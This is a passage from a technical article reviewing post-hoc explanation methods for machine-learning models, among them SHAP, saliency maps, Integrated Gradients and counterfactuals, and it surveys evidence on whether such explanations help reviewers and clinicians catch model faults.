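$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills in the missing values from a baseline, which may be a single reference input or an average over many examples.

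Take "neither detects" as the baseline for the braking systems, so that an unrevealed sensor counts as detecting nothing. There are only two orders, camera first and radar first, so the camera's value is

$$\phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac12\big[v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(c,r) - v(r)\big]$$

- AND system: $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0.5$
- OR system: $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$

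The radar also gets 0.5 in both systems, because the two sensors are interchangeable. In the AND system, the camera contributes only when the radar has already detected the obstacle, and in the OR system only when the radar has not, but averaging over both cases gives the same score.

A reviewer could tell the systems apart with one more query, by entering a scene in which only the camera detects something and checking whether the car brakes. One query is enough because $\phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac12[1 + v(c) - v(r)]$ for any system that brakes when both sensors detect something and doesn't when neither does, so a score of 0.5 means that the camera alone has the same effect as the radar alone. Without the scores, the reviewer would need to test each sensor separately. However, calculating the scores required all four rows of the table, so whoever calculated them already had the answer.

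SHAP can also report interactions between features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes an approach that takes a feature's value when a second feature is always present and subtracts its value when the second is absent. For the camera and radar, this gives $1 - 0 = +1$ in the AND system and $0 - 1 = -1$ in the OR system. The drawback is the number of scores, since a model with 20 features has 190 pairs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that an exact breakdown may need interactions among all the features at once.

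Interactions between features can also make Shapley values misleading. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. If all three equal 1, they get the same Shapley value. Yet setting $X_1$ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 2, while setting $X_2$ to zero would lower it to 1.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline; a missing feature scores zero; and if a model changes so that a feature's contribution never shrinks, its score does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes $v$ is already fixed, and that the choice of $v$ has its own consequences. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that different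 choices of $v$ produce different Shapley values for the same model. The proof therefore does not show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. A common approximation, Kernel SHAP, tries a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, but it weights the subsets so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

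### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps of images. Near a particular image $I_0$, they approximate the network's score $S_c$ for a class such as "pedestrian" with a straight-line function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

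Training a network involves calculating how its error depends on each weight. Simonyan and colleagues hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find how the score depends on each pixel. This gives a gradient for each of the pixel's three colour channels, and the map's brightness at that pixel is the largest of the three in absolute value. The map needs only one backward pass through the network, so it is very fast to compute.

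The weakness is that a gradient describes only tiny changes. A network may be so sure it has found a pedestrian that no slight change to any pixel affects the score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving in a straight line from a baseline $u$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$. If $G_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the pixel's score is the average of $G_i$ along the way, multiplied by how much the pixel changed:

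$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 G_i\big(u + t\,(x-u)\big)\,dt$$

Let $c$ and $r$ be the two sensors' confidence levels, from 0 to 1, so that the AND braking system outputs $cr$ and the OR system outputs $c + r - cr$. When both levels are 1, the plain gradient for each sensor is 1 in the AND system and 0 in the OR system, which is the difference the reviewer wants to see. Integrated Gradients gives each sensor 0.5 in both systems, as SHAP does. Although it is the more sophisticated method, it is less useful for this question because it also includes gradients far from the actual input.

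### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes how to search for the smallest change to an input $x$ that would produce a different output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a wrong output and the second penalises distance from the original. The computer starts from a random $x'$, adjusts it to reduce the total, and keeps increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals. The suggested distance $d$ adds up the changes to each feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to give counterfactuals that change only a few features.

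For the AND system, the closest counterfactual changes one sensor: "If the camera had not detected the obstacle, the car would not have braked." For the OR system, it changes both. Closest counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two systems. But a search may not find the smallest change. For the AND system, it could return "If neither sensor had detected the obstacle, the car would not have braked," which is also true of the OR system.

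A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that race affected the decision, but *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual changing only their income does not show that race was irrelevant. For image classifiers, the smallest change that alters the answer is often a faint pattern of noise that people can hardly see, so the counterfactual is true of the model but explains almost nothing to a person.

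### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map for a photo of a bird usually outlines the bird, which looks right, but an edge detector would outline it too without using a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including the image classifier Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. If a map describes what a network has learned, randomizing the weights should change the map a great deal.

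| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient; Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer) | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative gradients on the way back); Guided Grad-CAM | Did not change |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Still looked similar, but positive and negative scores no longer matched |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A developer who looked only at the map could have concluded that the network had learned to recognise digits.

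Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers choose the random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on the image classifier it introduced, and randomising the weights did change the maps.

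Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for a given task, but passing it is little evidence that the method's explanations are true of the model. A method that highlighted the pixels with the least influence on a network's output would also pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients) on four data sets, with measures taken from what the interviewees counted as disagreement. One measure is the share of features that two methods both rank in their top $k$:

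$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
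- For an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Some of the higher scores are less impressive given how much agreement chance alone would produce. COMPAS has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, so two random rankings would have a feature agreement of about 71% on average.

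Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. For the OR system, the plain gradient gives the camera a score of 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 0.5. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, and users may not know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, since LIME and Kernel SHAP both remove patches and could share any error this causes.

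*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This may spare users some confusion, but such agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right than agreement the model was not trained to produce.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this difference to hide how a model treats real inputs. The paper's example model judged COMPAS defendants by race alone, unless it detected an artificial input, in which case it used an irrelevant feature instead. Some diesel cars cheated similarly, reducing their emissions only when they detected a test.

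LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, although race still determined every real decision. SHAP was fooled less often, ranking something other than race first for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the model used two irrelevant features. The version that fooled SHAP also differed slightly from the original racist model, matching its decisions in 91% of real cases. Results were broadly similar for a model that judged German loan applicants by gender.

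Slack and colleagues found that the trick failed when the model could not reliably tell artificial inputs from real ones. A reviewer who makes realistic changes, such as altering only the race in a real defendant's record, is therefore harder to deceive. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes modifying the explanation methods as a defence. Testing the model's decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues prefer, would also avoid the problem if the tests used real cases.

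An honest developer can run into the same weakness by accident. If a network behaves strangely on images with grey patches, LIME's explanation will reflect that behaviour, even though no camera will produce such an image.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether scores like SHAP's can answer simple questions about a model near a given input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose, or whether the output depends at all on the watermark on an X-ray. Its main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it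 would get if its function were the whole model.

A model with a single input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose the model estimates the probability of a pedestrian from the brightness of the scene. At the current brightness it gives 0.8, and its average over the baseline is 0.5. Completeness then requires the brightness to score $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$. This positive score doesn't mean that a brighter scene would raise the probability further, because the score would be the same if the probability had peaked at a lower brightness and was now falling.

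The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take many values close to the current one, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple behaviour of almost any kind elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now consider any rule that looks only at the scores and decides between two local behaviours, such as "depends on the watermark" and "does not". Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting dependence that it can guarantee for every model in the class, and its specificity is the same guarantee for correctly finding no dependence. The theorem states that

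$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin detects dependence half the time when it exists and correctly reports its absence half the time, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. A rule guaranteed to detect dependence at least 90% of the time might correctly report its absence only 10% of the time.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks than on the worst model in their class. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiments were rather harsh, because they tested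 single pixels and a reviewer would usually care about a whole region.

The theorem leaves several options open. It does not apply if the model is known to be simple, and most methods describe a linear model correctly. Plain gradients reliably answer questions about small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend ignoring the scores and querying the model directly, which works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a reviewer wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% could change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

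A computer can run 20,000 queries quickly, and LIME may use thousands for a single explanation. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. By the same formula, one pixel needs about five queries and 100 pixels would need about $10^{40}$. Direct queries are therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as a watermark, but not for searching every combination of pixels.

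### When an explanation rules something out

A result first released in 2025 asks a broader question: does an explanation give its reader any information about how the model treats other inputs? The current version, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, starts from what the reader already knows, which is that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees. Seeing the output for an input $x_0$ narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give that output. Seeing the explanation as well narrows it to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$ of inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs on $S$ that was possible before:

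$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

This is a very weak requirement, yet common explanations fail to meet it when the class is complex. The results in the table assume that the data can fall anywhere in the input space and that the explanation is calculated exactly. An "anchor" is an if-then rule together with the share of matching inputs that get the same answer.

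| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is limited in size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
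| Closest counterfactual | (No such case among those studied) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs for the middle column all use the same idea. A sufficiently flexible model can be altered in a tiny region so that it produces the required explanation, while its outputs stay the same at every other input that anyone checks. The same alteration can be made around each explained input, so the negative results hold for a thousand explanations as well as for one. Closest counterfactuals are an exception because each one gives information about a whole region. If the smallest change to an input that alters the answer has size 5, then no smaller change alters it.

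Günther and colleagues also show that when two features always have the same value in the data, SHAP still tests the model on inputs where they differ, so its scores can depend entirely on cases that never occur there. The braking systems would have a similar problem if the camera and radar agreed in every test drive, because the AND and OR systems would then have behaved identically. But the missing cases are the important ones for a safety reviewer, because they include every sensor failure.

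An explanation can be informative without answering the reader's question. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 rule out a system that ignores its radar, but the reader cannot tell from them whether the car brakes when a sensor fails. Calling an explanation "uninformative" means only that the reader can rule nothing out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely. They cover only tabular data, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm.

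### How well the remedies work

A better baseline can distinguish the two systems in the original braking example. It replaces "neither detects" with a baseline in which each sensor independently detects something half the time. Each sensor then scores 0.375 in the AND system and 0.125 in the OR system. But with three sensors, different systems can still get the same scores under this baseline. Suppose one system brakes when at least two sensors detect an obstacle, and another brakes when exactly one or all three do. When all three detect it, every sensor scores one sixth in both systems, yet only the first system would still brake if one sensor missed the obstacle. An engineer would not design the second system, but a neural network's behaviour is learned rather than designed.

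Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that Integrated Gradients generally did better with one baseline than with another, though often still no better than guessing. They add that choosing a suitable baseline for a task in advance requires already knowing a lot about the model and the data.

**Stability checks** repeat an explanation with new random samples or slightly different inputs to see whether it changes. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that no improvement to the methods can remove instability, because it is a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. This goes too far, because if a model's gradient can change only slowly, a gradient explanation can change only slowly too. The instability comes from the model's complexity, and Günther and colleagues show that a gradient known to be stable around an input is informative. But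 stability does not guarantee the right answer to a reviewer's question. For example, SHAP's scores are exactly 0.5 every time for both the AND and OR systems.

**Faithfulness tests** compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. The most common kind removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. This works well on the braking systems, where removing the camera's detection lowers the AND system's output by 1 and the OR system's by 0. A reader who took 0.5 to be the camera's effect would discover the mistake. As a similar check for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple model fits the altered copies. With equal weights, LIME's formula for either braking system is wrong by 0.25 in every row of the table, which gives the reader a reason not to rely on it.

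Removal tests are harder to interpret for images. If greying out a pedestrian's legs lowers the score, the legs may have mattered, or the network may have reacted to the grey patch. Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by training a new network on images with those parts missing, but it then tests that network rather than the one that will go into the car. Researchers can also build models whose workings they already know and check explanations against them, although, as Krishna and colleagues point out, the correct explanation is unavailable for most real models. Tests can also conflict. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation does well on other measures of quality even though it failed the randomisation tests.

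**Restricting the model** has the strongest theoretical support, because every entry in the right-hand column of the table above depends on knowing something about the model. A developer could limit the depth of a decision tree, or train a neural network whose output cannot change faster than a set rate, and tell the reader about the limit. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which people found the gradients of more robust image classifiers easier to interpret. These findings are evidence only of plausibility, and Günther and colleagues leave the implications of their theorems for images to future work.

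The limit also has to be tight enough for an explanation to be useful. A tree with a maximum depth of 20 can have more than a million endpoints, so under that limit SHAP would count as informative but might rule out almost nothing. Nobody has yet worked out how much an explanation reveals under a given limit, or how much a reader would need to know before relying on the explanation.

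## Whether explanations help people find faults

Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to respond to zebra crossings instead of people, and a heat map faithfully highlights the white stripes. The map only helps if someone looks at it and realises that the stripes are a problem. How hard that is depends on what the person is trying to do:

- **Check a suspected fault.** A reviewer already suspects zebra crossings and wants to know whether the detector relies on them.
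- **Find an unknown fault.** The reviewer has no particular suspicion and wants to know whether anything is wrong.
- **Judge a single output.** Someone using the system has to decide whether to believe it this time. A car's passenger has no time for this, but a doctor reading a scan might.

### The photographer's tag

Explanations have exposed some faults that nobody suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos. They recognised horses almost equally well, with test scores of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

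The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner of some photos, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

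Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the fault by editing photos. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was really reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

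The tag was easy to find because it was visible, always in much the same place, and common. If a shortcut appears in a share $p$ of the images and a reviewer looks at $n$ heat maps chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those images contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a tag appears in a fifth of the photos, a reviewer who looks at maps for ten randomly chosen photos has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the tag. The chance is less than 10%, even with a hundred maps, for a shortcut that appears in one photo in a thousand, and the reviewer still has to notice it.

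The neural network had a fault too, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object. The network needed square images, so they had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photos of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. They found the fault only with SpRAy, a program that sorts heat maps into groups so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

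Grouping might have helped the company Bhatt and colleagues described, which could review heat maps for only one video at a time. But a person still has to decide which groups reveal faults. SpRAy found four groups for the older model's horse photos: horses with riders, tags in upright photos, tags in wide photos, and wooden hurdles. Relying on hurdles is a less obvious mistake than relying on tags, but a model that does so will do badly on horses in a field.

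### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Success stories leave out the faults people missed. To count those, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. To plant a known fault, they added one of three signals to every training image of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

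They then checked that the networks had taken the bait. For hand X-rays with the tag on the "pre-puberty" class, they calculated

$$\Pr\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

This is the share of other X-rays that the network $f$ reclassifies as pre-puberty when the tag is added. They called a network faulty if the share was above 85%, and sound if it was below 10% for every class and all three signals.

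The researchers tested four kinds of heat map by measuring how similar pairs of maps looked. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for hand X-rays and the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map highlighting only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
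| Sound network on a tagged image, and a map highlighting only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When a reviewer who suspects the tag looks at tagged images, the faulty network's maps highlight it. But the sound network's maps highlight it almost as much, so the reviewer may reject a good model. For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient maps matched the tag more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). The blurred background was much harder to detect. On blurred hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the correct answer.

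A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at untagged images. On those images, guided backpropagation produces much the same maps for the faulty and sound networks, so the maps don't reveal the fault. The other methods' maps were only weakly similar, so they may or may not contain some trace of it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and sound models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In practice, though, a reviewer usually has only one model, and training a sound version for comparison would require knowing which shortcut to remove.

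Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't use heat maps. With TCAV, the reviewer collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how sensitive the network's answer is to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. But it only tests concepts the reviewer thinks of. When the researchers looked only at scores for the bones a radiologist would examine, they could not tell faulty networks from sound ones.

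The other method ranks training images by their influence on a result. Faulty networks did better than sound ones on a measure of whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the image in question. Because such a match looks like a sign that the network has learned the right features, a reviewer could have come away with more confidence in the faulty networks.

Finally, the researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These were the median answers:

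| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV decided against the faulty model. But the explanations seem to have raised some doubts among people without a warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while those with no explanation gave both a 4. Still, a reviewer who is undecided won't stop a bad model from going into use. Specialists might do better than this group, a quarter of whom had no familiarity with machine learning.

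### Data scientists who explained faults away

People who build models professionally can also miss faults that an explanation shows clearly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool that plots the effect of each feature in an interpretable model. The researchers had altered the data to create the kinds of problems data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the plots.

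The researchers asked about the relationship between age and income, so everyone had a reason to look at the spike. They also counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as success. Even so, only four of the 11 people succeeded. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

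Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. People who saw these were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content entirely. But they were no more likely to express suspicions about the model or data, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all respondents rated it more ready than not. One person who had seen a scrambled explanation made up a story about educated, married people with full-time jobs and concluded that the model made sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do this.

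These results show that a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of how much the reviewer has found. They don't show that explanations made people worse at finding faults, because neither study included a group without a tool.

### Missing a mistake while reading a correct formula

People might do better if they could be sure that the explanation was faithful. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that added up weighted features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants could also see the model's formula, which left no doubt that the explanation was faithful.

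The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone reading the formula could have worked out why, yet in the first experiment, people who could see it followed the bad prediction more closely than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which used lower prices, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the difference was not statistically significant.

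The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd apartment because they were focused on the formula. In the fourth experiment, they added an on-screen note telling some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the mistake better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. These results suggest that a doctor should reach a diagnosis before looking at the computer's, and that a warning about unusual inputs may be more useful than an explanation.

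The participants were ordinary people guessing prices, and the formula was an interpretable model, not a post-hoc explanation. But since the formula was completely faithful, the experiments show that faithfulness alone doesn't make people better at catching mistakes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The clearest clinical test is a study, published in 2023, of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. Sarah Jabbour and other Michigan researchers showed the clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the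 researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps of the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the low bone density of older patients. A clinician who understood the map could have concluded that the model was relying on age and ignored its advice. But the maps reversed only about two points of the 11-point drop caused by bad advice. Even that gain may have been due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of about seven points. Heat maps might help a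 little, but they fell far short of making a biased model safe to use.

More recent evidence is much the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the predictions, and 88.5% once the maps were added, and this last increase was not significant. Because the maps always came last, any benefit from practice should have favoured them.

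*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* used a similar sequence and found that adding explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful varied their confidence more from case to case. The study suggests that they were using the explanations to adjust their confidence, but this is an improvement only if they were more confident when they were right.

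Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who also saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But a combined score like this can rise because people accept more correct recommendations, even if they reject no more incorrect ones. Other positive results have a more serious version of this problem. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so an explanation that only made people more likely to follow the advice would have appeared to help.

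The AI's correctness seems to matter more than its explainability. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* identified four factors that researchers had often studied: the AI's correctness, its explainability, the clinician's expertise, and the clinician's existing attitude to AI. Correctness and existing attitude had the most consistent effects.

### The "false hope" argument

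Two years before the Michigan study, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that explanations were unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. A heat map, they argued, shows where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the map highlights the lower part of one lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch, which a radiologist would also look for, or to the outline of the heart, or to a texture produced by the scanner. A doctor will tend to assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what the doctor would have used, and so will credit the model with sound reasoning that was the doctor's own.

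Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing of the model than on explanations of its outputs. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring explanations for opaque medical models.

The data scientists who found reasons for scrambled explanations did much what Ghassemi and colleagues describe. The Michigan study suggests the problem goes further, because clinicians still followed the advice when the maps pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray. However, it didn't test the central case, in which the map highlights the right place but the model uses the wrong feature there. Clinicians would presumably find that even harder to detect.

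*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments from both sides, including the reply from defenders of explainable AI that a simplified explanation can still be useful. The ideal gas law, for example, is a simplification that helps people understand how real gases behave. This is a fair answer to the objection that heat maps leave things out. But a doctor can't tell from a heat map where it stops being reliable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that people need to know this about any simplified model.

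In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of the criticisms but argue that explanations still matter for how people and machines work together, and that clinical testing alone cannot prevent people from losing control of these systems. This is a good reason to want explanations that work, but it isn't evidence that doctors can use current ones to catch a wrong diagnosis.

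The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "false hope" suggests. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor these systems". An auditor can study many cases at length and edit the images to test a suspicion, while a doctor with one patient and one heat map can do little of this.

### Which tasks explanations help with

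Explanations have the best record at checking suspected faults, as long as the fault is visible and the reviewer confirms it by changing the input. But they are also easiest to do without in these cases. Anyone who suspected the photographer's tag could have pasted it onto a picture of a car without making a heat map first. The heat map was valuable because it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect the tag.

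Explanations could therefore help most by drawing attention to faults that nobody suspects. They sometimes do this, but not reliably, and they work better for common, visible shortcuts than for rare or subtle ones. When doctors judge a single output, the evidence gives little reason to expect an explanation to help them catch wrong advice they would otherwise miss.

It follows that finding nothing suspicious in a set of heat maps is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose one model in five has a hidden shortcut, and inspecting heat maps would expose it 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability of a hidden shortcut falls only from 20% to

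$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 15\%$$

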